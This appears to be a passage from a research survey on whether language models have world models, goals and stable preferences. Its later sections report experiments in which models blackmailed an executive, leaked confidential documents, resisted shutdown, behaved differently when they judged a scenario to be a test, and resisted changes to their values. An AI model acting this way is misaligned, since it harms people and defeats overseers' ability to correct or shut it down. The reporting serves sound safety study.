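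Truth probes did well under a stricter test. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) gave Llama-2 models simple statements and looked for a direction in the activations that separated true statements from false ones. Some of these sets are easy to classify from wording alone. For example, a statement that ninety-something is larger than another number is usually true. Garg's wording-only baseline scored 0.97 to 0.99 on number comparisons, so a probe score of 0.99 on those sets is almost no evidence that the model represents truth.

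Marks and Tegmark also tested whether probes trained on one subject worked on another. Probes trained on comparisons of numbers were right 97 per cent of the time about whether a Spanish word had a given English meaning. Wording learned from the number statements does not help with this task, and Garg's floor was 0.49, no better than chance.

Transfer sometimes failed badly. Marks and Tegmark trained a probe only on statements that one number was *larger* than another, then tested it on statements that one number was *smaller*. It was right 7 per cent of the time on the middle-sized model and 55 per cent on the largest. On the middle-sized model, the probe nearly always gave the opposite of the right answer, so it had probably learned something like "the first number is big", which tends to be true of correct "larger" statements and incorrect "smaller" ones. The successful probes were trained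 on both kinds of statement. Someone who had trained only on the first kind could have concluded that the middle-sized model had no general representation of truth.

Marks and Tegmark also intervened on a model's activations. They had the model judge the statement "The city of Chicago is in Canada", but replaced some of its activations with those from the same statement about Toronto. Replacing activations at certain points in the text pushed the model's answer from false towards true. The result counts against Saba's premise that a language model cannot decide what is true, at least for simple facts the model has learned. It doesn't show that the model has beliefs in Saba's sense.

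The last claim is that chatbots internally represent the person they are talking to. In a 2024 study, Chen and colleagues trained probes to read a user's age, gender, education and social class from the activations of a Llama-2 chatbot, with 94 to 98 per cent accuracy. Garg got 92 to 98 per cent by counting words and groups of letters in the conversations. GPT-3.5 and a Llama-2 chatbot had written those conversations while playing users with a given attribute, so the text contained clues to that attribute by design.

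As Garg points out, the chatbot may still have a picture of its user, and these conversations cannot settle whether it does. Even if it had none, that would not be very reassuring. If counting words is enough to guess someone's age, a model may not need an elaborate picture of a person to aim a scam at them.

### Rhymes chosen in advance

A map or a list of facts is static, whereas LeCun has in mind a model that predicts what will happen next and what effects its own actions will have. Gurnee and Tegmark likewise call their coordinates "basic ingredients" of a world model rather than a full one. The best-known internal evidence that language models look ahead comes from how they write verse.

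Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) introduced the experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku's rhyming couplets. The researchers split the model's activations into features, components that each respond to a recognisable concept. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break.

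The interventions made the case much stronger. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit", so the chosen word had shaped the middle of the line as well as the end. They also inserted words unrelated to the poem. In a random sample of 25 poems, the model ended its line with the inserted word 70 per cent of the time, and rewrote the line to suit it.

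Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, argue that nobody should say a model is planning without causal tests. A probe could predict many future outputs of a model that always writes 0, 2, 4, 6, even though counting in twos requires no planning. They require the model to have an internal representation of a future word that causes it to write both that word and something leading up to it.

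Researchers tested whether Qwen-3, a family of open models, plans ahead, using prompts such as "Someone who handles financial records is". To continue with "an accountant", the model has to choose "an" before it writes "accountant". Among the models whose features they studied, only the largest, with 14 billion parameters, chose "an" reliably. Switching off its features for "accountant" made it worse at choosing "an". In rhyming couplets, the Qwen models often identified a rhyme in advance but seldom chose the earlier words to suit it.

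Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) reached a broader conclusion in *What's the Plan?*. They tested 23 open models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters. For each pair of rhymes, they averaged a model's activations over lines with each rhyme, then added the difference between the averages to the activations at the end of a new first line. After a line that ended in "wing", one of Google's Gemma models wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing" without steering and "Soaring above bathed in a golden light" when steered towards "-ight".

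Maar and colleagues then deleted the first line and the last word of the second, and had the model fill in the missing word. It chose the intended rhyme more often than chance, so the rest of that line must have been leading up to it. They say all the models they tested plan this way.

Part of the disagreement is about where the rhyme comes from. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, trained linear probes at the line break on models from three families, Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3. The probes could decode the coming rhyme in the largest model of each family, but only Gemma-3-27B used that information there. When Ma and Rui swapped in activations from a couplet with a different rhyme, Gemma switched to the new rhyme 63 per cent of the time at the best layer. The largest Qwen and Llama models almost never switched, and kept using the last word of the first line as they wrote.

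Maar and colleagues could steer every model at that last word, but steering at the line break had a pronounced effect in only two of the Gemma models. Altering the last word changes what the model has to rhyme with, so it is weaker evidence of a plan than altering a word the model has already chosen, as Anthropic's researchers did.

### What a failed search shows

One good probe, backed by an intervention, can refute the claim that a particular model has no world model of a particular domain, as happened with Othello-GPT. A failed probe is much weaker evidence for the claim, because the model may encode the information in a way the probe doesn't test for. In 2022, linear probes on Othello-GPT did barely better than probes on an untrained network, but in 2023 linear probes read the board from the same model almost perfectly.

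Chawla and colleagues provided an even clearer example by training one network on both Othello and a copy of the game with the names of the squares scrambled. The two sets of directions that the network used to represent the board had nearly the same structure, but one was rotated relative to the other. Before the researchers corrected for the rotation, the similarity between the sets was 0.03, no higher than chance. After they rotated one set to match the other, it was 0.98, compared with 0.68 for random directions treated in the same way.

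Researchers can also miss evidence by looking in the wrong place. Someone who changed only the line break in the largest Llama model would have found no control over the rhyme, even though changing the word before the line break controlled it well.

A probe may also score poorly because the data contain too little information to find. Garg trained small transformers to estimate an effect from several studies of varying reliability, and probed them for the studies' combined precision. On noisier data the probe's R² fell from 0.64 to 0.40, but the highest R² the data allowed also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47. The probe recovered 78 per cent of the headroom on the original data and 82 per cent on the noisier data, so its lower R² isn't evidence that the network represented precision less well.

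Anthropic's researchers ran into the same problem when they found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. They could not tell whether the model had improvised the other half or their tool had missed the plan.

A failed search is stronger evidence when the same method has succeeded on something similar. Hanna and Ameisen found planning in Qwen-3 on the "accountant" task, so finding little in its couplets with the same tools is some evidence that it plans little there. Ma and Rui also ran their probes on ordinary text, where predictions of the word eight tokens ahead were no better than guesses from word frequency. In couplets, where the rhyme came about eight tokens after the line break, the same kind of probe did far better. This is fairly good evidence that these models don't routinely hold a specific word that far ahead in a form that a linear probe can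 read. As with Nim, the researchers had dealt with one likely reason for the failure other than a lack of ability.

None of these experiments shows a model predicting what its own actions will do in the world, so they don't settle LeCun's narrower claim that language models lack this ability. They do rule out the broader claim that language models represent nothing beyond the surface of text. An argument for low risk based on the narrower claim would need a search over several encodings and layers, not just a probe that found nothing, and the search method would need to have already found such predictions in a system known to make them.

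## Behavioural tests of whether a model has a world model

Behavioural tests need only a model's inputs and outputs, whereas probes need its activations, which outsiders can rarely access for commercial models. Behavioural tests also address whether a model's predictions are all consistent with a single picture of the board, which the Othello probes left open.

### Why legal moves prove little

The simplest behavioural test is to count how often a model's next move is legal. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) use a variant of Connect 4 to show that this test can mislead. Players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full, and any column with room left is a legal move. If each column holds 1,000 discs, a program that picks columns at random, with no information about the board, makes a legal next move in more than 99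 per cent of positions.

The program's lack of a world model shows only when a column fills up, perhaps hundreds of moves later. According to the Myhill–Nerode theorem, a result about systems with finitely many states, for any two different states, some sequence of moves is legal from one and illegal from the other. That sequence may be long, so a test that checks only the next move can miss the difference.

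Vafa and colleagues therefore test longer continuations in two ways. To test compression, they take two sequences of moves that lead to the same state and check whether the model allows the same continuations after both. To test distinction, they take two sequences that lead to different states and check whether the model identifies the continuations that are legal from only one of those states.

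### A map of Manhattan

They applied both tests to transformers trained, without a map, on taxi routes through Manhattan. Their data included 4,580 intersections, and each route listed a start, a destination and a series of moves such as "north" or "south-west". One model was trained on shortest routes, another on shortest routes with the street lengths randomly altered, and a third on random walks.

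All three models looked excellent by the usual standard. Nearly every move was legal, and 97 per cent of the first model's routes between new pairs of places were the shortest possible. The researchers then added detours. At some steps, they made the taxi take the legal turn that the model had ranked last.

| Training routes | Next move legal | Compression | Distinction (recall) | Valid routes, 10% detours | Valid routes, 75% detours |
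|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | ~100% | 0.10 | 0.20 | 6% | 0% |
| Shortest, altered lengths | ~100% | 0.05 | 0.24 | 4% | 0% |
| Random walks | ~100% | 0.50 | 1.00 | 100% | 51% |

Vafa and colleagues also reconstructed the street map that the models' routes implied. Even the random-walk model's map had streets running in impossible directions and flyovers crossing other streets. To check whether occasional errors could explain this, they added random errors to correct routes at the same rate as the model made them, and the resulting map was much closer to the real one. They concluded that the model was very far from having recovered the street map.

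Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, found an accurate map inside the random-walk model. For 99.6 per cent of intersections, they could tell from the activations at least 90 per cent of the time that the taxi was there. They could also recover where a legal move led in 89 per cent of cases. The model used this information to navigate. When they altered its activations to place the taxi at a different intersection next to the destination, it chose the right move from the new position 93 per cent of the time. It never chose that move when they left the activations alone.

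The model failed because it lost track of which intersection it was at. It stores thousands of intersections as overlapping patterns of activation, and when the signal for the current intersection weakens, the pattern for another can take over. This happened mainly when the taxi had already made many moves and was still far from its destination. That situation hardly ever arose in training, but detours and the compression test both produce it. Beckmann and colleagues checked 146 pairs of routes and found that the activations identified the correct shared intersection in every pair, although 94 of the pairs failed the compression test. The earlier check with random errors had ruled out isolated slips, but it could not rule out that the model had an accurate map and lost its place on it.

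Strengthening the signal for the correct intersection raised success under detours from 63 to 72 per cent and the compression score from 0.52 to 0.69. The repair was only partial, so either the method was crude or something else is also wrong.

For the other two models, Beckmann and colleagues could identify only 13 and 17 per cent of intersections with the same accuracy. The behavioural tests had therefore correctly detected two poor maps, but they had also made a good map look incoherent.

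Vafa and colleagues found that Othello-GPT, the model with the internal board, passed both the compression and distinction tests and played almost perfectly despite detours. Another Othello model, trained on championship games, failed both tests, and its play broke down as soon as it faced detours. Skilled players avoid most legal moves, so their games are a narrow sample of what the rules allow.

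### Learning a new task from a few examples

A second test looks at how a model learns. Someone who understands Othello, and who learns that a certain position counts as a "1", will also answer "1" when a different order of moves leads to the same position. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, turned this idea into what they call an inductive bias probe. Despite the name, it examines behaviour and not activations. For a game, it works as follows:

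1. Give every board position a random label, 0 or 1.
2. Pick 100 sequences of moves and label each with the label of the position it leads to.
3. Fine-tune a copy of the model on these examples.
4. Have the copy label new sequences.
5. Repeat with 100 different sets of labels, and compare the answers to pairs of sequences.

Let φ(x) be the position that a sequence x leads to, and let m(x) be the fine-tuned model's answer. The two measures are

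R-IB = P( m(x) = m(x′) | φ(x) = φ(x′) )

D-IB = 1 − P( m(x) = m(x′) | φ(x) ≠ φ(x′) )

R-IB is high if the model *respects* state, giving the same answer to sequences that lead to the same position. D-IB is high if it *distinguishes* states, giving different answers to sequences that lead to different positions. Both are needed because a model that always answered "1" would have a perfect R-IB but the worst possible D-IB. Two different positions get the same random label about half the time, so even a perfect learner would not reach 1 on the raw D-IB. The published scores are rescaled so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative.

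Vafa and colleagues tested a transformer trained on 20 million Othello games. It scored 0.703 on R-IB and 0.624 on D-IB. Its top move was legal about 90 per cent of the time according to the paper's text, and 99.9 per cent according to its table. They concluded that models like this one do not rely on the board when they learn new tasks.

The Othello-trained model had evidently learned something about the board from its 20 million games that the two measures missed. When it and a transformer with no Othello training were both trained to say which colour had more discs on the board, the Othello-trained model was right 96 per cent of the time and the other 75 per cent. On the two measures, the transformer with no Othello training scored 0.708 and 0.843 after fine-tuning on the same small datasets, so by those scores alone the first model would seem to have learned nothing useful from the games.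 The measures also came from a narrow sample of 210 openings, all reorderings of the same ten moves.

### Five false laws of gravity

The best-known result from the 2025 study concerns planets. Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on the simulated orbits of 10 million solar systems. It predicted positions in new solar systems with an R² above 0.9999. To find out whether it had also learned the physics, they fine-tuned it to predict the force between a planet and its sun, which Newton's law gives as

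F ∝ m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses and r is the distance between them. They then used a program that searches for the formula that best fits a set of numbers. On five samples of solar systems, the model's predictions gave five different formulas, all wrong. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), in which distance has no effect at all. A simple predictor that had access to the true masses, positions and velocities produced Newton's law all five times.

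The five formulas show that the model's force predictions followed no single law. The model probably hadn't learned five separate laws, though, because the search program returns a formula even when no sensible one fits.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, blamed the way the original study had set up the model. The study had split the range of each coordinate into 7,000 separate tokens, so the model had to learn from scratch that token 3,000 lies next to token 3,001. It learned this only roughly, and without accurate positions it could not work out distances or forces.

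Liu and colleagues trained new transformers on plain coordinates, adding some noise to make the models robust. When a model's context was limited to the last two positions, a linear probe recovered the force from its activations almost perfectly (R² of about 0.999). With a context of 100 positions, the probe recovered the force less accurately (about 0.9) but recovered the dimensions of the elliptical orbit almost perfectly (0.998). The second model had learned something closer to Kepler's description of orbits than to Newton's, and it predicted long stretches of orbit more accurately.

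Liu and colleagues used simpler simulations and did not repeat the fine-tuning test, so a model with an accurate internal representation of force might still fail it. But their result shows that "no world model" does not follow from "no Newtonian model". A behavioural test compares a model with one description of the world, which the tester chooses, and the model may have learned another description that works just as well for the task.

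### Chess against an adversary

Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, used a stricter standard. They call a model sound if its next move is legal after *every* legal sequence of moves. One counterexample disproves soundness, so they built adversaries to look for one. The strongest adversary plays White and always picks the legal move that makes an illegal reply most likely.

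None of the 24 chess models tested, each with 86 million parameters, was sound. The models with the most training data made legal moves 99.75 to 99.98 per cent of the time in ordinary tests. But the strongest adversary forced one of these models, trained on 10 million random games, to make an illegal move in 97 per cent of games.

The same adversary beat a model trained on 16 million human games in only about 39 per cent of games, but those games started from openings in the model's training data. When each side first made 30 random moves, the figure rose to 86 per cent. Walker and Lyons (2026), in *Chess-World-Model*, found a similar but milder effect in small networks that they trained to report the exact position after every move. Their largest networks were right at least 99.95 per cent of the time on human games, but 96.6 to 99.0 per cent of the time on random games of the same length.

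Soundness is a demanding standard. A grandmaster who made one illegal move in a lifetime of chess would fail it, but nobody would conclude that the grandmaster has no model of the board. Balogh and Jelasity show that these networks' knowledge of the rules is unreliable, especially in unfamiliar positions. This unreliability matters a great deal to anyone who depends on the networks, though less to an argument that they cannot play chess.

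Harang, Naradowsky and colleagues (2025), in *Tracking World States with Language Models*, devised a test for models whose activations are out of reach. They gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, the moves of a real game and told it to write out the resulting position. Comparing the two boards square by square would be misleading, because a board with a missing king matches the true one on 63 of 64 squares but makes no sense as a position. So they compared the moves that each board allows. If S is the true position and S̃ the one the model wrote, then

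pₘ = the chance that a random series of m legal moves from S̃ is also legal from S

With m = 4, this was about 0.6 for the shortest games, cut off at 5 moves, and about 0.015 for the longest, cut off at 50. GPT-4o's own next moves remained almost always legal, but choosing a legal move requires tracking much less than the whole board. Harang and colleagues note that the results depend on the wording of the prompt and that a model may track a position without being able to write it down.

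### Tests on general-purpose models

Most of these models were small networks trained on a single task. They are easy to study because researchers know exactly what world they should have learned, but results from them are weak evidence about a large language model trained on much of the internet.

Both studies by Vafa and colleagues included a test on such models. The 2024 study used puzzles about seating three people in three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle in which the clues fully determined the seating. But when two sets of clues allowed the same seating arrangements, it accepted the same further clues after both sets only 21 per cent of the time. The best of the eight models did so 53 per cent of the time.

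"What Has a Foundation Model Found?" (2025) tested o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on five solar systems. For each one, the models received a planet's path and ten values of the force on it, without being told that the numbers were forces, and had to predict the other 440 values. Most of their predictions were poor. The models could surely have stated Newton's law if asked, so they failed either to see that it applied or to carry out the calculation. This was not the full inductive bias probe, which requires fine-tuning, because the researchers could not fine-tune these commercial models.

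Other tests more directly address LeCun's claim that language models cannot predict the consequences of actions. *From Word to World* (2025) measures how well models predict what happens next in text-based environments. In a simulated science laboratory, Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy rose from 57 to 73 per cent when it was given three examples, and open models fine-tuned for the task reached 98 per cent. In a simulated online shop, where far more can happen, models given a few examples levelled off in the mid-50s. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) tests how well models simulate a computer, including its error messages and the contents of files changed many steps earlier. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 came first with an average score of 72.93. These models make many mistakes, but the claim that they cannot predict the consequences of actions at all is false for environments like these.

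People still learned unfamiliar worlds much better than models did in *AutumnBench*, a set of 43 small grid worlds with hidden rules. *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* (2025) reports that 517 people outperformed five leading reasoning models in every environment and on every type of task. That comparison is more than a year old, and newer models may do better.

The most recent test, *RetroChessBench* (Pricope, 2026), is harder to interpret. It gave GPT-6 Astra chess positions and told it to work out how the games had reached them. The model produced the required answer in 2 of 24 attempts without tools and 6 of 24 when it could run code. In one case it found a 47-move history (counting each side's moves separately) and declared a 45-move one impossible because a pawn would block a bishop's path, although the bishop could pass before the pawn got there.

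Pricope chose most of the 12 tasks partly because the model had failed them, so the scores do not estimate its general ability. The tasks also require proofs about earlier moves that the model is not shown, so a model could know exactly where every piece stands and still fail, as most human players would.

### Part of a world model

Two Othello positions can have different discs on the board but the same legal moves. Telling them apart does little to improve the predictions of a network trained only to predict the next move, at least until the game reaches a point where the difference changes which moves are legal. Vafa and colleagues found signs of this in 2025. When they fine-tuned a network to reconstruct the board, it often produced the wrong one, but the legal moves on the wrong board frequently matched those on the true one.

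The Othello transformer's D-IB was 0.458 for pairs of different positions with the same legal moves and 0.625 for pairs with different legal moves. Like the other four types of network, it was more likely to confuse different positions when they allowed the same next moves.

Beckmann and colleagues found similar grouping in the taxi model, where intersections with the same legal moves have similar activation patterns. The model also has an accurate map, and the grouping helps because the model can still make a legal move if it mistakes one such intersection for another. They also found that a smaller version learned which moves were legal and the rough direction of the destination before it could reliably tell individual intersections apart.

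Whether a model has a world model may not be a yes-or-no question. The Othello transformer has enough information about the board to make legal moves, but probably not enough to draw the whole board. A safety argument about such a system therefore needs an absence premise that specifies which distinctions the system fails to make, and a necessity premise that the harm depends on those distinctions.

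An agent that mistakes one computer for another will usually get an error message, but the taxi models had no such feedback and had to work out where they were from the list of moves alone. Their failures are therefore better evidence about long plans made without feedback than about an agent that can check the result of each step.

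## Experiments on goals and agency

A system can have an accurate picture of its surroundings without having goals, so researchers test for goals separately. In a safety argument, the claim that an AI system "has no goals" can mean that the system has no goals of its own, as Sacks and Gefter held, and so would never set out to do harm unprompted. It can also mean that the system will not pursue the goals people give it in harmful ways. The first claim could be true of a system and the second false, and the experiments provide quite different evidence about each.

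### Scoring goal-directedness

Goal-directedness is only part of agency. Fourie cites an account that lists it beside autonomy, efficacy, planning and intentionality. Researchers can, however, try to quantify it.

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, start from an idea of the philosopher Daniel Dennett, that we are justified in ascribing goals to something when doing so helps us predict what it will do. Their example is a mouse in the middle of a small grid, with cheese either to its left or to its right. Suppose the mouse moves towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time. The goal to be tested is a utility function U, which gives +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. To turn this goal into a prediction, they assume that the mouse chooses an action d with probability

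P(d) ∝ exp(β · E[U | d])

where β stands for how reliably the mouse acts on the goal. At β = 0 it moves at random, and as β grows it comes closer to always choosing the best action. They use whichever β predicts the mouse best, which here is the one that gives an 80 per cent chance of moving towards the cheese. The score is the improvement over random guessing, measured by the average logarithm of the probability that each prediction gave to what the mouse did:

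- Predicting from the goal: 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50
- Guessing at random: ln 0.5 = −0.69
- Score: −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19

A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two actions, and a mouse that moved at random would score 0. A mouse that always ran away from the cheese would also score 0.69, because a negative β predicts its behaviour perfectly.

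A low score is weak evidence that a system has no goals. MacDermott and colleagues warn that researchers can miss a goal they don't measure, as they would if the mouse were looking for warmth and they recorded only cheese. A high score can also be uninformative. If researchers let the goal be about the actions themselves, any system that acts predictably gets the maximum score, so measuring how goal-directed a language model is towards its own text would tell them little.

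One of their theorems is more useful for showing that a goal is absent. Let T be some distant outcome, and let S be a set of earlier variables that covers every route by which the system's decisions could affect T. Then

score for T ≤ score for S

Suppose a system can affect a later outcome T only through a set of earlier variables S. If its behaviour shows no directedness towards anything in S, it shows none towards T either. Researchers could therefore rule out goals about next year by testing for goals about tomorrow, provided they could list every way that tomorrow's events could affect next year's. That is feasible in the 40-square grid where they tested the measure, but hardly feasible for an agent with internet access.

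Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, ask how far a model uses the ability it has towards a goal that someone has given it. Their score is

GD = (R − R₀) / (R* − R₀)

R is the model's average result on a task, R₀ is the result of acting at random, and R* is the result the model would get if it used all the ability it showed on the separate parts of the task. A model that makes no effort scores 0 and one that does its best scores 1, regardless of how capable it is, so the formula measures propensity rather than capability.

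The experiments, run in the spring of 2025, tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. In one task, a model had to build the tallest possible tower out of two blocks, using a measuring tool that gave slightly wrong heights. Repeated measurements would average out the error. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, noted that it should probably measure again, and went ahead without doing so. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to using their full abilities. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped somewhat, but the model still fell well short of using its full abilities.

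This result is not reassuring. Developers want agents that do not slack off, and the test excluded the reasoning models of the time because they often invented the environment's replies. The score also covers only the goal in the prompt. A model that stopped measuring early might have been pursuing another goal, such as keeping its output short, which its developer may have trained into it. Everitt and colleagues raise this possibility. A low score for one goal therefore does not show that the model has no other goals.

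### Looking inside for goals and beliefs

A model may also fail at a task because it has misunderstood its situation. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) combines behavioural tests with probes to try to distinguish this from the lack of a goal. GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model from OpenAI, had to move through mazes to a goal square one step at a time, with the whole maze shown as text.

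In the smallest mazes, 7 squares wide, 97 per cent of the model's moves were the best available, compared with 79 per cent in the largest, 15 squares wide. Mirroring or rotating a maze, or swapping its start and goal, made no significant difference, so the model was not just following a habit such as moving right.

The researchers then added a key. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in all 100 runs. When they removed the door, which made the key useless, the model still picked up the key in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its wrong moves were towards the key. They suspect that the model had learned from games that keys matter, and that this sometimes overrode the goal in its prompt.

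To investigate the model's wrong moves, the researchers trained a probe to read the maze from its activations. The probe identified about 70 per cent of the squares correctly. It blurred the walls but placed the model and the goal less than two squares from their true positions on average. Of the wrong moves, 58 per cent would have been correct on the decoded map, so those errors may reflect a poor map rather than a weak goal. That figure is probably slightly too high, because two of the four moves are often equally good in an open maze, and a wrong move can match the decoded map by chance.

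The evidence that the model steers by this internal map is weak. Arghal and colleagues replaced some of its activations with those from a maze in which the goal or the model was somewhere else. The model's moves changed only when they replaced activations at every layer at once, either at the words describing the maze or just before the move. Replacing everything the network has computed from a description of the maze is much like giving it another maze. The interventions on Othello-GPT were much more precise.

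Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026) found a clearer causal link in *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*, though between beliefs and answers rather than goals and actions. They were testing whether the models act on beliefs and monitor them, which is one of a list of possible indicators of consciousness. They do not claim that the models are conscious.

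The researchers asked Llama-3.3-70B and Gemma-3-27B questions such as "What is the capital of France?" after a prompt that attributed a false answer (New York) to some source. They took the model's activations at points in its reasoning, inserted them into a separate run of the same model, and prompted that run to describe them. If the description mentioned Paris, they counted Paris as present at that point. An answer's "dominance" is the share of points at which it was present, and they compared the true and false answers by taking the difference between their dominance scores.

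On factual questions with no false claim, the median difference in favour of the truth was 0.45 for Gemma and 0.61 for Llama. When the prompt asserted the false answer, it fell to 0.21 for Llama and to −0.35 for Gemma, where the false answer dominated. Mentioning the false answer in an unrelated sentence had much less effect, so the models were responding to the assertion, not just to the word.

Next, while a model was still reasoning, the researchers strengthened the answer it had not chosen. This shifted the balance towards that answer in 66.7 to 85.4 per cent of cases, depending on the model and task, where chance would give 50 per cent. They counted any such shift as a success, even when the final answer did not change.

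They also tested whether the models could monitor these states. They showed each model examples labelled 1, 2 or 3 according to how dominant an answer had been inside it, without explaining the labels, then asked it to label new questions. Guessing would be right a third of the time. On factual questions, Gemma was right 42 to 48 per cent of the time and Llama 46 to 54 per cent, but on puzzles about pronouns Llama did barely better than chance. When the researchers injected an activation for the false answer on factual questions, Gemma gave that answer the top label 47 per cent of the time, up from 17 per cent.

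These two models seem to have beliefs, if a belief is an internal state that responds to what a system is told and guides what it does. This counts against Saba's view that a language model cannot hold beliefs it can reflect on, although the models' self-monitoring was modest and the experiment does not show how they use it. The models' only "action" was to answer a question, so the experiment shows nothing about whether they pursue an outcome.

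### Whether models have stable preferences

If a model had goals of its own, it should prefer some outcomes to others however anyone asked. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested 23 models on 500 outcomes, which ranged from receiving a pet parrot to AIs gaining the right to own property. They repeatedly made each model choose between two outcomes, in both orders, and then fitted a utility to every outcome. In their model the chance of preferring x to y is

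P(x ≻ y) = Φ( (μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²) )

where μ is an outcome's average utility, σ² is how much that utility varies from one occasion to the next, and Φ converts the result into a probability. If the formula fits a model's choices well, the choices are close to those of someone with a single consistent ranking.

The fit improved as models grew. Consistent preferences also avoid cycles, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z, and z to x. Random choices would produce cycles in a quarter of all triples, but the largest models produced them in less than 1 per cent. Mazeika and colleagues also asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum. The largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60 per cent of the time.

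"Utility Engineering" (Mazeika et al., 2025) concluded that value systems had emerged in the language models it tested, including some disturbing ones. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. Larger models were less willing to accept changes to their values, but they strongly opposed gaining power by coercion.

In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) suspected that the ranking of lives came from the forced choice. They had GPT-4o compare the same countries on two rating scales. The model again favoured some countries over others on the scale without a neutral option, but it chose "no preference" for every pair on the scale that had one.

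A forced choice can make a very slight leaning, or a habit of breaking ties the same way, look like a firm ranking. But a developer would train a model to give neutral answers, and Mazeika and colleagues had already noted that GPT-4o might deny such preferences if asked outright. The neutral answers therefore do not prove that the model would treat people equally when it had to act.

Khan and colleagues also ran a less direct test in which five models judged cover letters rewritten in contrasting cultural tones, such as individualist and collectivist. The models' preferences shifted with the number of points on the rating scale, the role the prompt assigned to them, and whether they had to give reasons first. In an ordinary opinion survey, reversing the order of the options or asking for a number instead of words often changed the models' answers by more than a typical difference between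 countries.

Large models rank outcomes consistently when the question takes one form, but the ranking may change when the question takes another. This is decent evidence against the idea that they have fixed values which one questionnaire can reveal. It is less reassuring about deployed agents, because a company may give its agent much the same prompt thousands of times. A preference that appears only under that prompt would still affect everything the agent did in that deployment.

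### Harmful means to an ordinary goal

*Agentic misalignment* (Anthropic, 2025) tested 16 models from several developers by putting them in charge of email at a fictional company. In some versions, the prompt gave the model a goal, such as serving American interests, and the company then changed direction in a way that conflicted with that goal. In others, the model learned that the company was about to replace it. Depending on the scenario, the model could blackmail an executive or leak confidential documents, though no prompt told it to do either. Each reported rate of blackmail or leaking comes from 100 runs.

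| Model | Blackmail: goal conflict and replacement | Blackmail: replacement only | Leaking: goal conflict only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% | 57% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% | 73% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | 0% | 99% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 65% | 1% | 4% |
| GPT-4o | 15% | 0% | 6% |
| Qwen3-235B | 9% | 0% | 76% |

When the models faced neither a conflict nor a threat, none blackmailed anyone, and only one leaked a document, in one run out of 100. This control shows that access to a secret was not enough to produce the behaviour.

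Anthropic's researchers had closed off the harmless ways of reaching the goal and repeatedly revised the prompts to make two Claude models misbehave, so these figures do not estimate how often models behave this way in ordinary use. The researchers found that models generally preferred ethical means when any were available, and at the time they knew of no case of this behavior in real use. The experiment shows that many models would take harmful steps for an ordinary goal under pressure, which refutes the claim that they never would.

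Instructions reduced harmful behaviour in this scenario but were not enough to prevent it. When the researchers told Claude Opus 4 not to use personal affairs as leverage and not to disclose confidential information, blackmail fell from 96 to 37 per cent and leaking from 96 to 75 per cent.

Claude Opus 4 may also have treated the scenario as a test. The researchers asked it to consider, before acting, whether the situation was an evaluation or real. It blackmailed in 55.1 per cent of the runs in which it said the situation was real, and in 6.5 per cent of those in which it said it was being tested. Anthropic suggests that the experiments may therefore understate the danger. But the model called the situation real in only about a fifth of runs, so its overall blackmail rate with the added question cannot have exceeded about 30 per cent, far below the rates in the table. Raising the question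 seems to have changed its behaviour a good deal, and what a model writes about its situation may not be what determines its choice.

### The shutdown dispute

Palisade Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, ran a simpler experiment in 2025. Its researchers gave 13 models a series of mathematics problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. A model counted as resisting if it managed to keep answering. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) reports that the three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, resisted in 88 to 95 per cent of runs.

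Palisade then told the models to comply with shutdown, which lowered the rate to 2 per cent for o3 and 0 for GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate was still 67 per cent when the instructions made clear that it should comply even if this interfered with the task. It fell to 2 per cent when the prompt gave shutdown priority over every other instruction.

Researchers on Google DeepMind's interpretability team thought Palisade's original instructions were ambiguous, and examined Gemini 2.5 Pro's written reasoning in the same setting. *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity* attributes the model's resistance to shutdown to a misguided attempt to finish what it took to be its main task, and reports that the resistance vanished once the prompt stated clearly that shutdown took priority. Thorstad adds that three leading models stopped resisting entirely when the prompt also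 explained how to allow the shutdown, or when it said that a more capable system would replace them. These results are hard to reconcile with a strong wish to survive.

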